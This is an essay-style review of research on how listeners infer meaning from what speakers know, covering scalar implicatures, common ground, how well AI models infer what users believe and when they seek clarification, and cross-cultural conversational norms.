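What the speaker knows also affects inferences that don't depend on a word like "some". If someone remarks that the library walls are blue, a listener may wonder why they mentioned it and conclude that the walls used to be another colour. A first-time visitor, though, might just be describing the walls. In *Why are you telling me this?*, a set of four studies with 777 participants, people were more likely to infer a change when the speaker knew the place and was not generally talkative.

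All these experiments put the speaker's knowledge in front of the participant. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, asked whether it matters when the task gives no reason to think about it. Their participants played a card game in which a written description identified the winning card. In the crucial rounds the description might be "some of the symbols are stars", the one visible card showed nothing but stars, and the other card lay face down. Choosing the hidden card meant that the player had inferred "not all". (Earlier rounds pushed players towards one reading or the other, which is the priming in the title.)

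In an experiment with 195 players, about half believed that the descriptions came from people who had seen both cards and wanted the player to win. The others learned only that a description would appear on the screen. Players who believed a person had written the descriptions drew more implicatures, and a second experiment with 110 people found the same.

Porrini and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effects of cooperativeness and knowledge, because the partner always had both. People may also concentrate harder when they think someone is helping them. Porrini and colleagues reply that greater concentration should have affected all the descriptions equally, whereas in the first experiment the partner mattered more for "some" than for descriptions like "there is a star". But that difference disappeared in the second experiment, which used improved materials, so the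 reply is not very strong.

### Is the inference automatic?

On Grice's account, the listener needs a view of what Laura knows before inferring "not all". Two other accounts give her knowledge a smaller role. On Levinson's default account, the listener infers "not all" from the word "some" and only afterwards considers the speaker, which occasionally suspends the inference. On the grammatical account of Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector, a sentence can contain a silent counterpart of "only", so that Laura's "some" means "only some". In the standard version of this account, as Buccola and Haida (2018) describe it, grammar produces "not all", while reasoning about the speaker produces conclusions about ignorance, such as that Laura doesn't know whether all the letters have cheques.

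Readers slowed down at "some" when the narrator was well informed, which counts against the default account. If they inferred "not all" every time and then withdrew it for the narrator who had skimmed the report, we would expect them to slow down for that narrator instead.

The grammatical account has more support. In Grice's derivation, listeners can conclude that Laura does not believe all the letters have cheques without assuming that she is well informed. They need that assumption only to reach the stronger conclusion, that she believes at least one letter has no cheque. Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector (2019), in *Distinctions between primary and secondary scalar implicatures*, tested the two conclusions separately and found that people can reach the stronger one even when nothing presents the speaker as well informed. This is a difficulty for Grice's account, but Schwarz's observation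 may resolve it, since people who presume that speakers are informed unless told otherwise would also reach the stronger conclusion.

The word "or" is harder for Grice's followers to explain. "Ann or Bill will come" often suggests that they won't both come. But someone who says this apparently doesn't know which of them will come, so the listener can hardly reach that conclusion by assuming the speaker is fully informed. Schwarz concedes that grammatical theories easily predict this inference and that his own models don't, though he isn't sure how robust it is.

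The experiments rule out a fixed inference that listeners draw regardless of what the speaker knows. Listeners could still decide whether a sentence contains a silent "only" partly from what the speaker knows, and Porrini and colleagues suggest that grammatical theories should include this. If a listener has wrongly decided that Laura opened every letter, all the theories predict the same inference, "not all". The choice of theory matters more when the listener never thinks about what Laura has seen.

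### The listener's own knowledge

A listener who doesn't think about what the speaker knows may rely on their own knowledge instead. Psychologists have mostly studied this with physical objects. In a 2000 experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, which Katsos and colleagues describe, a speaker and a listener sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects, with some compartments closed on the speaker's side. The speaker asked for "the small candle". Both could see two candles, but only the listener could see a third, smaller one. Listeners looked at the third candle more often and for longer, and in related experiments some reached for it.

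Joy Hanna and colleagues objected in 2003 that the hidden candle was also the best match for the words, since it was the smallest. They repeated the experiment with two identical red triangles, one of them hidden from the speaker. Listeners now tended to look at the triangle that both people could see, and were quicker to choose it. Daphna Heller and colleagues also found that listeners use the speaker's perspective from the earliest moments, but listeners still paid attention to the hidden object. They were twice as likely to look at a hidden duck when the speaker could see another duck as at a hidden bar of soap. Heller later proposed that listeners weigh their own perspective and the speaker's at the same time, which fits these results better than the idea that they start from their own and correct themselves afterwards.

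In these experiments the listener only had to find the right object. Katsos and colleagues added an implicature. Participants saw four cards, one in a shaded area the speaker could not see, and followed an instruction such as "Pick the card with pears". In the first version 59 participants read the instructions, and in the second 49 heard them.

| Cards that match "pears" | What the listener has to do | Correct (two versions) |
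|---|---|---|
| Pears alone; pears and bananas; speaker sees both | Draw the implicature | 96%, 93% |
| Two cards with pears alone, one hidden | Take the speaker's view | 90%, 93% |
| Pears and bananas; a hidden card with pears alone | Take the speaker's view and drop the implicature | 78%, 75% |
| Two cards with pears alone, one hidden; pears and bananas | Take the speaker's view and draw the implicature | 93%, 92% |

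In the third row, the speaker can see only one card with pears, so she has no reason to mention the bananas that are also on it. But the listener can also see a card with only pears, which is hidden from the speaker, and "the card with pears" seems to mean that one. More than a fifth of answers were wrong, and more than nine in ten of those were the hidden card.

The participants could keep track of who saw what. When they were asked in the second version to pick the card that the speaker couldn't see, they got it right 99 per cent of the time. The experimenters had also told them that the speaker could not ask for that card.

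Katsos and colleagues suggest that performance depends on whether a listener's own perspective produces a single answer. In the fourth row, an egocentric listener faces two equally good cards, and may notice the problem and reconsider. In the third row, only one card is good, so nothing prompts the listener to reconsider. Guessing probably also explains part of the gap. An egocentric listener who has to choose between two identical cards will be right half the time, so the 10 per cent error rate in the second row of the first version could mean that up to 20 per cent of answers were egocentric.

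An earlier study by Richard Breheny and colleagues involved a similar clash but found no sign that listeners relied on their own knowledge. In that study, a screen came down in front of the speaker on some trials, whereas in the card task one card was hidden from the speaker on every trial. Seeing the screen come down may have reminded listeners to consider what the speaker had missed.

The clash in the third row could easily arise in an office. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to delete "the test database". The developer knows of only one, called "test-old", but that morning a colleague created another, called "test", and is using it. The assistant can see both, and "test" matches the request exactly. If the assistant considers only what it can see, it deletes the colleague's work, and it has no reason to ask first because the request seems clear.

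### When the user is wrong about the problem

AI agents often see more of a system than the person instructing them does. The user of a coding agent may have seen one error message, while the agent can open every file and run commands. The user may leave things out and may also ask for the wrong thing.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BASIS*. A user runs a Python program, gets a message saying that a package is missing, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed packages). An agent that does as it is told will reinstall the package without fixing the error. A better agent works out that the user has seen only the message, checks which environment is active, and switches to the right one.

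To see how common this is, the researchers had software experts read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 47 of them, the opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The experts traced 25 of these problems to the user's limited view of the project and another 17 to the user's preferences, experience or assumptions. Following the instruction literally would not have been enough in any of the 47.

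In 22 of those sessions the agent followed the instruction literally. In 16 it asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken picture of the problem, the equivalent of asking which version of the package to reinstall. It noticed the gap and acted on it in only 9, or 19.1 per cent. The 47 per cent may be too high for coding sessions in general, because the sample included only sessions with more than eight turns, and sessions tend to be shorter when a request works first time. But how often sessions go wrong doesn't affect how poorly the agents did in the ones that did.

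BASIS is a benchmark of 390 invented cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences, each built around a user's mistaken belief. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as you would a stock cube. A weaker model suggested adding egg yolk or cornflour to make it blend. GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go in the pot and described how to prepare it.

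Ruan and colleagues first asked models only to help the user. They then asked the models to infer the user's belief and background and use these in the solution, first with no earlier conversation, then with five turns, then with ten. The table gives the average solution score, out of 100, across the four subjects.

| Model | Just help | Infer beliefs, 0 turns | Infer beliefs, 5 turns | Infer beliefs, 10 turns |
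|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 62 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 58 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 53 | 62 |

Asking models about the user's beliefs first added 5 to 13 points. Asking them to reason step by step helped much less (GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 that way), so the gain came from reasoning about the user, not just from reasoning longer. Average scores fell when models were given a different user's beliefs. The models could evidently infer a fair amount about what users believed, but often did not use it unless prompted.

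Earlier conversation helped more than the prompt, and most of that gain came within the first five turns. The reason is less clear, because a longer history contains more evidence about both the user's beliefs and the problem itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, ten turns raised the score for identifying the user's belief by about 14 points and the score for the solution by about 31, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing more about the problem. An assistant can also use those turns to revise its estimate of what the user knows.

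Every case in BASIS contains a mistaken belief, so the benchmark can't measure whether the same prompt would make models find mistakes in sensible requests. That matters because 53 of the 100 real sessions opened with a complete and correct instruction. The researchers also left out the strongest models available at the time.

### Characters who know too much

Language models can make the same mistake as the people who picked the hidden card. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) studied models that play characters in games. The program gives the model a full description of the scene, including things that the character can't hear, see or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's character knows no Spanish, so when a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character shouldn't know.

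Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. To remove lucky guesses, Zhang measured how often replies gave away the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named the twin's fact. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, the difference was 67 percentage points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know, and 72 when the character couldn't hear it.

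Most of the models could correctly say what the character had perceived. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 did so in at least 87 per cent of scenes, but they leaked the secret about as often in the scenes they got right as in the rest. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then correctly added something about the parking lot.

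Most proprietary models did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points when the scene just listed the languages the character knew, and 3 when it had more room to reason. But low scores could depend on small details of the input. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 after several such changes together. A model that accounts for a user's limited view in one product may therefore fail to do so in another.

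The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what its character could perceive. In a second set of scenes, this cut the average leak from 61 points to zero, and characters could still report what they had heard. A coding assistant can't use this remedy because it needs the facts that the user lacks. If it saw only the error message, it would reinstall the package too.

The listener could instead keep the two views apart by working out what the user has seen and would mean by the request before comparing that with the actual state of the system. Zhang tried something similar by asking models to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This cut the leak by about 65 per cent on average, but it worked only when the list was right. Six models wrongly listed speech that the character couldn't hear in 39 to 93 per cent of cases.

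## The first exchange with a new user

In the BASIS benchmark, models helped much more effectively once they had five turns of earlier conversation with the user. A new user has no earlier conversation with the assistant. Suppose a new user writes, "The staging deploy is broken again. Can you sort out the config?" The assistant has no record of the earlier breakages or of what this person has already tried, but it can still make some inferences. People who talk about a "staging deploy" usually work with software. If the project folder holds one configuration file, "the config" is probably that one. And "again" shows that the writer takes it for granted that the deploy has broken before.

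### Clues that need no shared history

Strangers can acquire a good deal of communal common ground in a few sentences. In *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter (2004) imagine June and David meeting at a party and discovering that they both teach at the University of Illinois. June can now say "the stadium" or "the road to Chicago" and expect David to know which she means. Someone who mentions a staging deploy similarly shows which other technical words they probably know, but not which local places they know.

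The setting can also make one reading stand out. Clark and Bangerter describe a 1983 experiment in which a student named Sam stopped people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph of a garden with four kinds of flower, and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" without indicating which flower he meant. When one kind was slightly more prominent than the others, 55 per cent of people described it straight away and the rest asked which one Sam meant. When none was prominent, only 15 per cent described a flower without asking.

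A second experiment kept the setting the same and changed the wording of the question. Sam showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, beside his budget director, David Stockman. When Sam asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When Sam asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20 per cent answered "Stockman" and nobody answered "Reagan". Everyone else asked which man Sam meant. The two men were equally prominent in the picture, so people must have used the expectation built into each question. They also needed to know that students would find Reagan more familiar, and that knowledge is communal common ground.

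A speaker can even rely on something the listener has not heard of before. If June says "I went for a walk this afternoon. The park was beautiful," David will infer that the walk took her through a park. Linguists call this a bridging inference. This inference can take a little work. People needed about a fifth of a second longer to read "The beer was warm" after a sentence about picnic supplies than after one that mentioned beer.

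All these inferences assume that the speaker designed the utterance for this particular listener to understand. Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that listeners often can't settle on a single interpretation without this assumption. The people on the Stanford campus could make it because Sam was standing in front of them and could see that they had the photograph. A new user may not know whether the assistant can see the project folder, or may have pasted in a message written for a colleague. In either case, "the config" wasn't designed for the assistant to understand, so the fact that only one file fits is weaker evidence that the user meant that file.

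### Finding out what the other person knows

A first message also gives some evidence of how much its author knows. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, one group of people answered general knowledge questions and described pictures. A second group then read the descriptions and judged which of two people knew more. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they had only one description to read. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this evidence is useful but rather weak.

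People who can talk to each other also get evidence from the replies. *References in conversations between experts and novices* (Isaacs and Clark, 1987) studied pairs of people talking about postcards of New York landmarks. Some knew the city well and others did not. Within a few exchanges, partners worked out whether the other person knew the city well and adjusted how they referred to the landmarks.

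People who knew New York used more proper names. A name such as "Rockefeller Center" is short, but it helps only a partner who knows the place. A description of the flags and the skating rink takes longer and works for anyone looking at the picture. Pairs also became more efficient as they referred to the same things again. (How pairs build up a shorthand over many rounds is a longer story.)

Using a name is a good way to test a partner's knowledge because the speaker has to assume a lot. As Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus point out in *What's in a Name?*, the speaker has to know that the partner is familiar with the thing and knows it by that name. A partner who answers "got it" probably does know the name. If the partner asks "is that the one with the flags?", the speaker still learns something, and the question takes little time. Speakers seem to consider in advance the risk that a partner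 won't know a name. In *The role of prior knowledge and expertise on choice of referring expression*, they used names less often for rare objects than for common ones, and less often for new objects than for those both partners had learned together.

An assistant may be able to estimate a new user's knowledge with little effort by using one technical term in a short reply and seeing how the user responds. This works only if the user gets an early chance to respond. An assistant that answers the first message with a long page of instructions makes dozens of assumptions about what the user knows before it gets a response to any of them.

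### How a presumption becomes common ground

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how two people agree on what a phrase refers to. The speaker presents a noun phrase, and the listener either accepts it or signals a problem. If there is a problem, they repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept the result. They try to keep their joint effort low, so in most cases the speaker uses a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation continue.

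Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that people can't properly update their common ground without checking that they have understood each other. In their example, Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet. He might presume that Barbara knows the slang. If she tells him to sit down, he has evidence that she understood, but if she asks what breed they are, he knows he has to explain.

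Moving on is an easy way to accept what someone has said, but a listener who has misunderstood without noticing will also move on. The misunderstanding may then surface much later, when it is harder to trace.

In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 two-person conversations from a public chat channel where human volunteers helped strangers with Ubuntu, a free operating system based on Linux. The people in them had only text to communicate with and usually had to build common ground from scratch. Three computer science students marked each place where the conversation stalled because the two people had different ideas of what they shared. Sarkar and colleagues call this friction.

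In one conversation, a helper assumes the user can use the `cd` command, which changes the current folder. The helper writes, "If you got that far, the cd command should be easy," and asks what error it is giving. The user asks what to type. In another conversation, a helper tells the user to "try" a command, and the user types the word "try" as part of it and gets an error because no such command exists. An experienced Linux user would hardly notice that the instruction could be read two ways.

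Repairs can go wrong in the same way. When a helper suggested checking something with the program `nmap`, the user asked "how about nmap?", meaning "how would I use it?" The helper took this as a suggestion and answered, "yeah, i said nmap", so the user had to ask again.

Friction occurred in 61 per cent of the conversations, including 53 per cent of those that solved the problem and 64 per cent of those that did not. Sarkar and colleagues call the link between friction and success significant, but with only 60 solved and 140 unsolved conversations, a gap of that size could well be due to chance. The overall rate may also be higher than in ordinary support chats, because the sample favoured long conversations, where friction was more common.

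How people responded to friction may matter more. In a subset of 70 conversations, helpers or users left 31 per cent of explicit repair requests unanswered (about 11 of 36) when the conversation made no progress, against 23 per cent (about 17 of 75) when it made some. The numbers are again small, but the difference is in the direction Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would expect, since a repair needs both people.

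The researchers also asked language models to find the friction. The best of them, GPT-4o, did better when someone had openly asked for a repair than when the misunderstanding was implicit. It also marked friction in far more places than the annotators did. GPT-4o is now an old model, but even a much better one would have trouble matching the annotators, because they often disagreed with each other about where friction occurred.

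### What could be shared and what has been confirmed

Until a listener accepts a reference, it is only potential common ground, something the two people could share. It becomes established common ground once they have confirmed it well enough for their purpose. The difference is easy to miss when both already have access to everything they need to understand each other.

Speakers seem to be sensitive to whether a listener has shown that they understand. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had people describe a set of figures to one partner several times and then to a new partner. References were less efficient when the new partner had heard the whole earlier conversation and seen the figures but had not taken part. This partner had the same information as a participant but had given the speaker no sign of having understood.

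Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested whether language models that can process images make the distinction. They used the Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ slightly. For example, the guide's map may show two parked vans where the follower's shows only the lower one. When the guide says "the parked van", meaning the upper one, the follower may head for the lower one without noticing the misunderstanding.

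An earlier project had recorded what each person took 13,077 references to mean, across 128 conversations. Li and colleagues marked one reference at a time and asked a model whether the two people currently understood it in the same way. They did for 72 per cent of the references. For most of the others, the listener had not yet settled on a landmark. The two people had settled on different landmarks in only 239 cases.

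The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model the researchers examined most closely. In every row, the model's input also included the conversation up to the end of the current leg of the route.

| Extra information | Answered "yes" | Correct when understanding matched | Correct when not yet settled | Correct when misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Both maps | 73% | 82% | 52% | 46% |
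| Guide's map only | 79% | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Follower's map only | 79% | 87% | 42% | 26% |
| Written list of differences between the maps | 72% | 81% | 54% | 37% |
| Blank images | 18% | 22% | 91% | 87% |

With the maps, the model answered yes more often, which helped when the two people understood each other but hurt when they hadn't yet settled the matter. A written description of the maps had nearly the same effect, while blank images made the model answer no most of the time, so the effect came from the information about the landmarks rather than the pictures themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark both people could be talking about as one they had agreed on.

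The overall accuracy figures make the improvement look larger than it was. Both maps raised accuracy from 61 to 74 per cent, but a program that always answered yes would get 72. If matching and non-matching references count equally, accuracy rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. The maps did help the model tell the cases apart, but mostly they made it more likely to say yes. It also became more confident when it was wrong. On references that didn't match, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 24 points to 40.

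Maps had mixed effects on the other four models. They raised the share of yes answers from 48 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 28 to 40 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, and from 11 to 23 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, which still answered no most of the time. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share fell from 37 to 23 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that the Gemma models had trouble reading the hand-drawn maps.

All five models are small and had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants. The models also only overheard the conversation, whereas an assistant taking part in it could ask which van the guide meant.

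A coding assistant could easily make this mistake, though, because it can often see every file in a project, much as the model could see both maps. If the user asks for a change to "the config" and the folder contains a file called "config", the user plausibly means that file. But it is only potential common ground until the user has seen which file the assistant means and has not objected. An assistant could give the user that chance by naming the file before changing it.

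### Who does the grounding in conversations with AI

In practice, users seem to do most of the work of establishing shared understanding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of conversations. Two contain real exchanges between people and OpenAI models, about 55,000 from WildChat and about 13,000 from Bing Chat. The third contains 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a human played the assistant.

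The researchers sorted what people and assistants did into three categories:

- Advancing acts show that something has been understood. They include acknowledging a request, simply taking the next turn, and following up, as in "Can you make it longer?"
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. One is to clarify: "Do you want a story, or a plan for writing one?" Another is to over-respond, covering several possible requests at once.
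- Addressing acts deal with a failure. The user may correct the assistant, reword the request, or abandon the session and start again.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the conversations, and agreed reasonably well with the researchers on a sample of 30.

| | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that correct the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User's turns that reword a request | 5% | 4% |
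| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Models were therefore three times less likely than their own users to start a clarification, and about sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. But human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, so a low rate is not unique to models. The human assistants may have needed to clarify less, since their users rarely had to correct them. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed between the data sets.

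The last two rows show the clearer contrasts. Models tended to supply everything the user might have wanted instead of finding out which thing they meant. This sometimes works, but the user has to find the useful part, and the assistant learns little about what they meant. Models also acknowledged requests very often. People normally take an acknowledgement as evidence of understanding, so a user who gets one before every answer, right or wrong, is either misled or learns to ignore it.

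Trouble was more likely to occur after earlier trouble. In WildChat, 12 per cent of first turns contained an addressing act, but after an addressing act the chance of another on the next turn was 30 per cent. In Bing Chat the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. Smooth starts also tended to continue. In WildChat, the share of advancing acts rose from 32 to 47 per cent after an earlier one. An early misunderstanding may well cause later ones, as it did for the helper who assumed that `cd` was easy. However, hard requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern, and the logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

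### Can a model tell when to check?

To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They first trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, what the user would do after the assistant replied. This is hard to predict without seeing the reply, and the model scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They kept the messages for which its predictions were correct and most confident.

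Some of these messages are badly underspecified, such as "I need to remove a heart". Others are clear but need some background, such as "What causes tailbone pain?" The benchmark counts a clarifying question as correct for both kinds, and a follow-up as correct for open-ended work such as naming a blog. About a quarter of the messages need neither, so the model should just answer them.

None of the seven models scored above 27 per cent. They nearly always answered directly when they should have, but took the right initiative in only about 2 per cent of the other cases. They did little better than an assistant that never asked anything, which would score 24 per cent on the test set. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, asked for clarification somewhat more often than the rest, but in only 4 to 8 per cent of the cases that needed it.

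The attempted remedy used the forecaster. If it predicted trouble, the system added an instruction to ask for clarification, and if it predicted a follow-up, an instruction to make one. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54 per cent. The gain shows that even a small model can ask when something prompts it to, so the difficulty lay in recognising the occasion. But a similar forecaster had also chosen the test messages, which gave the remedy an advantage it would not have with ordinary users. RIFTS also checks only whether the model asked, and a pointless question can count as a success. (Deciding when a question is worth the interruption requires weighing the cost of a wrong guess.)

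These results are too old to show how current assistants behave, and some of the messages are outdated too. One asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Shaikh and colleagues classed it as needing clarification partly because the models of the time could not look up current information. An assistant that can search the web might reasonably answer without asking for clarification, but RIFTS would mark that answer wrong.

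Newer studies have mixed results and measure slightly different things. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which models that process images did not start grounding acts in the way people do during conversations about pictures. The coding agents in Ruan and colleagues' sessions asked questions more readily, but only to confirm details of a mistaken request.

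## Speakers who follow other conventions of conversation

If a man is asked where his mother is and answers, "She is either in the house or at the market," most English speakers would conclude that he doesn't know which. In 1976 the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Keenan (who later published as Elinor Ochs) reported that listeners in Madagascar did not usually conclude this. Speakers there regularly withheld information that people wanted. People eagerly sought any news that was not yet public, and anyone known to have it enjoyed some prestige until others learned it.

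In another of Keenan's examples, someone asks how to open a door and is told, "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." The answer rules out opening it from the outside but doesn't guarantee that it will open from the inside. Keenan concluded that Grice's maxim of Quantity (say as much as is needed) did not hold for speakers of Malagasy.

A visitor who relies on that maxim may decide that the son can't help and ask the neighbours instead, even though the son knows exactly where his mother is.

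### Whether the maxims vary, or only the expectations

Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that people can break a maxim regularly and still rely on it. In Grice's theory many implicatures arise because a speaker has openly broken a maxim, so what matters is whether listeners draw conclusions from the breach. As a matter of logic, the remark about the door would be just as true if the door were sealed shut. Yet the person who asked presumably goes and tries it from the inside, and needs something like the maxim of Quantity to get that far. (Prince had to presume this, because Keenan did not say what the person concluded.)

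Prince's argument about the mother is less convincing. If the son gains prestige by holding back, listeners must notice that he could have said more, and Prince thinks they would notice only if they had expected him to. But people can recognise that someone has something valuable without expecting him to share it.

Much of what Keenan observed can be explained without new maxims. Suppose the listener starts with even odds that the son knows where his mother is, and that he will give the vague answer if he doesn't know. In a community where only one informed speaker in ten would also give that answer, hearing it lowers the probability that he knows from 0.50 to 0.09. If eight in ten would give it, the probability falls only to 0.44. Listeners in both communities reason the same way but expect different things of an informed speaker. Keenan also observed, as Prince notes, that people did follow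 the maxim when the information was easy to get, which fits this explanation.

The disagreement is therefore about a stronger claim, that listeners in some communities don't reason this way at all. According to Prince, proving this would take a community where nobody who heard "Some people left early" would infer that others stayed, and nobody offered five dollars to mow the lawn would infer that they would get no money for leaving it unmowed. Prince found nothing like this in Keenan's report.

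In *Minimal Maxims*, Haviland gives an example from Zinacantán, a Tzotzil-speaking community in the Mexican state of Chiapas. One man asks another whether he is going to the fiesta, and the other answers with roughly "I'm busy" (literally, he has agreed to be borrowed). This normally means yes, because people in Zinacantán typically "borrow" a man to help the holders of religious offices, whose duties are a central part of fiestas. An outsider would probably take it as a no. Both the outsider and a local listener assume that the answer is relevant, but they interpret it differently because they know different things about being borrowed.

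Haviland also recorded two Tzotzil-speaking flower sellers in a lowland town. When a customer asks one of them the price, he asks his companion how much the flowers cost, although he has been selling them all morning. The flowers belong to the companion, who alone has the authority to set the price. A listener who assumes that people ask only about what they don't know would misjudge this seller much as the visitor in Madagascar misjudges the son.

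Senft (2008), in *The Case*, argues that Grice's maxims of Quality and Manner do not hold in Kilivila, the language of the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea. The islanders ordinarily speak *biga sopa*, which Senft glosses as joking, lying or indirect speech that the speaker does not vouch for. If a remark offends a listener, the speaker can say that it was *sopa*, and etiquette then forbids the listener to take offence. To vouch for a statement, a speaker has to announce it with the set phrase "Now I will speak true language!" People seldom do so, because they cannot later dismiss the statement as *sopa*. Senft reports that a listener who feels insulted by such direct speech may hire a sorcerer to kill the speaker.

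Levinson had answered Keenan by saying that exceptional practices belong to particular kinds of talk and are meaningful because they depart from Grice's expectations. Senft finds this unconvincing, and it does fit the Trobriand case badly, because there the supposed exception is the normal way of talking. Still, Senft thinks that most everyday statements there are probably true, and a listener in doubt can call out "Sopa!" and see whether the speaker laughs or insists. Prince had argued that without any maxim of Quality people could learn nothing from each other's words, and Trobrianders clearly can. But Trobriand listeners wait for a sign that speakers vouch for what they say, whereas listeners elsewhere presume it unless something suggests otherwise.

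For a newcomer, the two positions differ mainly in how much there is to learn. If only the expectations vary, the newcomer has to learn how often informed people are vague and when they vouch for what they say. If the maxims vary, the newcomer also has to learn which kinds of inference people make. The evidence favours the view that only expectations vary, but it consists of fieldwork examples rather than controlled experiments like the bets on Laura's letters.

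### Two ways for a request to go wrong

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished two ways people from different cultures misunderstand each other. In pragmalinguistic failure, someone misjudges what a phrase conveys. In sociopragmatic failure, someone misjudges what is appropriate to say in the situation.

One of Haviland's recordings contains a request that an outsider could easily misjudge in the first way. A shaman has come to a house to perform a cure, and it is unclear whether the embers will keep the incense burning. She asks, "Don't you all have a bit of incense-wood?" and the hostess offers to fetch some. A guest who had learned Tzotzil from a grammar, and knew this form only as a way to ask for information, might mistake the request for a question. Though the guest would understand every word and be glad to help, they might answer "Yes, we do" and stay seated.

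*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives an example of a misjudgement of what is appropriate. An American employee emails a supervisor to ask for two more days to finish a report. The email opens with the supervisor's first name and a short pleasantry, makes the request, explains that a dashboard is out of date, and ends with an apology and thanks. The request is still clear when the email is translated literally into Japanese. But Japanese business etiquette calls for the supervisor's family name and job title, and writers often apologise before they ask for anything. A Japanese supervisor may therefore understand the request but think the employee presumptuous, when the employee meant to be friendly.

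Thomas thought learners' misjudged wording was easier to correct than their ideas about what one owes a superior. A learner can simply be told how people use a phrase, but ideas about what one owes a superior are closer to a person's values, and people may not want to change them.

The two failures are sometimes connected. Keenan's son and the visitor differ over whether it is appropriate to keep news to oneself, so the visitor also misreads what "either in the house or at the market" conveys.

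### How helpful is "quite helpful"?

British and American speakers share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so researchers can look for a few specific assumptions that differ. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked people in both countries to interpret remarks containing "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely". In one story, Amy asks a friend for tips on baking bread and tells her, "You've been very helpful." Participants rated how helpful Amy had found the tips. They did the same for the remark without "very", so the researchers could measure what the word added.

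The first experiment had 23 British and 26 American participants. "Quite" added less for the British than for the Americans, and "very" added more, each by about 0.28 standard deviations. The other three words showed no reliable difference.

In a second experiment, with 39 people, the judgement came from a narrator, who had nobody to be polite to, instead of from Amy. The difference between the countries disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite", which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in each country. In a third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. These ratings helped predict how people interpreted the remarks overall, but differences in the ratings between the countries did not explain the differences in interpretation.

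Machino and colleagues then fitted an RSA model in which the speaker has three concerns: informing the listener, being kind, and saving effort. The value to the speaker of choosing words $w$ in state $s$ is

$$U(w \mid s) = \phi_i \cdot \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + \phi_s \cdot U_s(w) - C(w)$$

The first term measures how well a literal listener would recover the state. $U_s(w)$ is the politeness rating from the third experiment, and $C(w)$ is the effort of adding a modifier. The weights $\phi_i$ and $\phi_s$ set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind. The rest of the calculation works as in the developer example.

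An example with invented numbers shows what these settings do. The tips may be a little, fairly or extremely helpful, with equal priors. Amy can say "helpful" (true in all three cases), "very helpful" (true only in the last) or "quite helpful". "Quite helpful" is true in the lower two cases if a speaker uses "quite" to soften, and in the upper two if the speaker uses it to strengthen. The table gives the listener's conclusion on hearing "quite helpful", with $\phi_s = 0$ and, unless stated otherwise, $\phi_i = 1$ and no extra effort.

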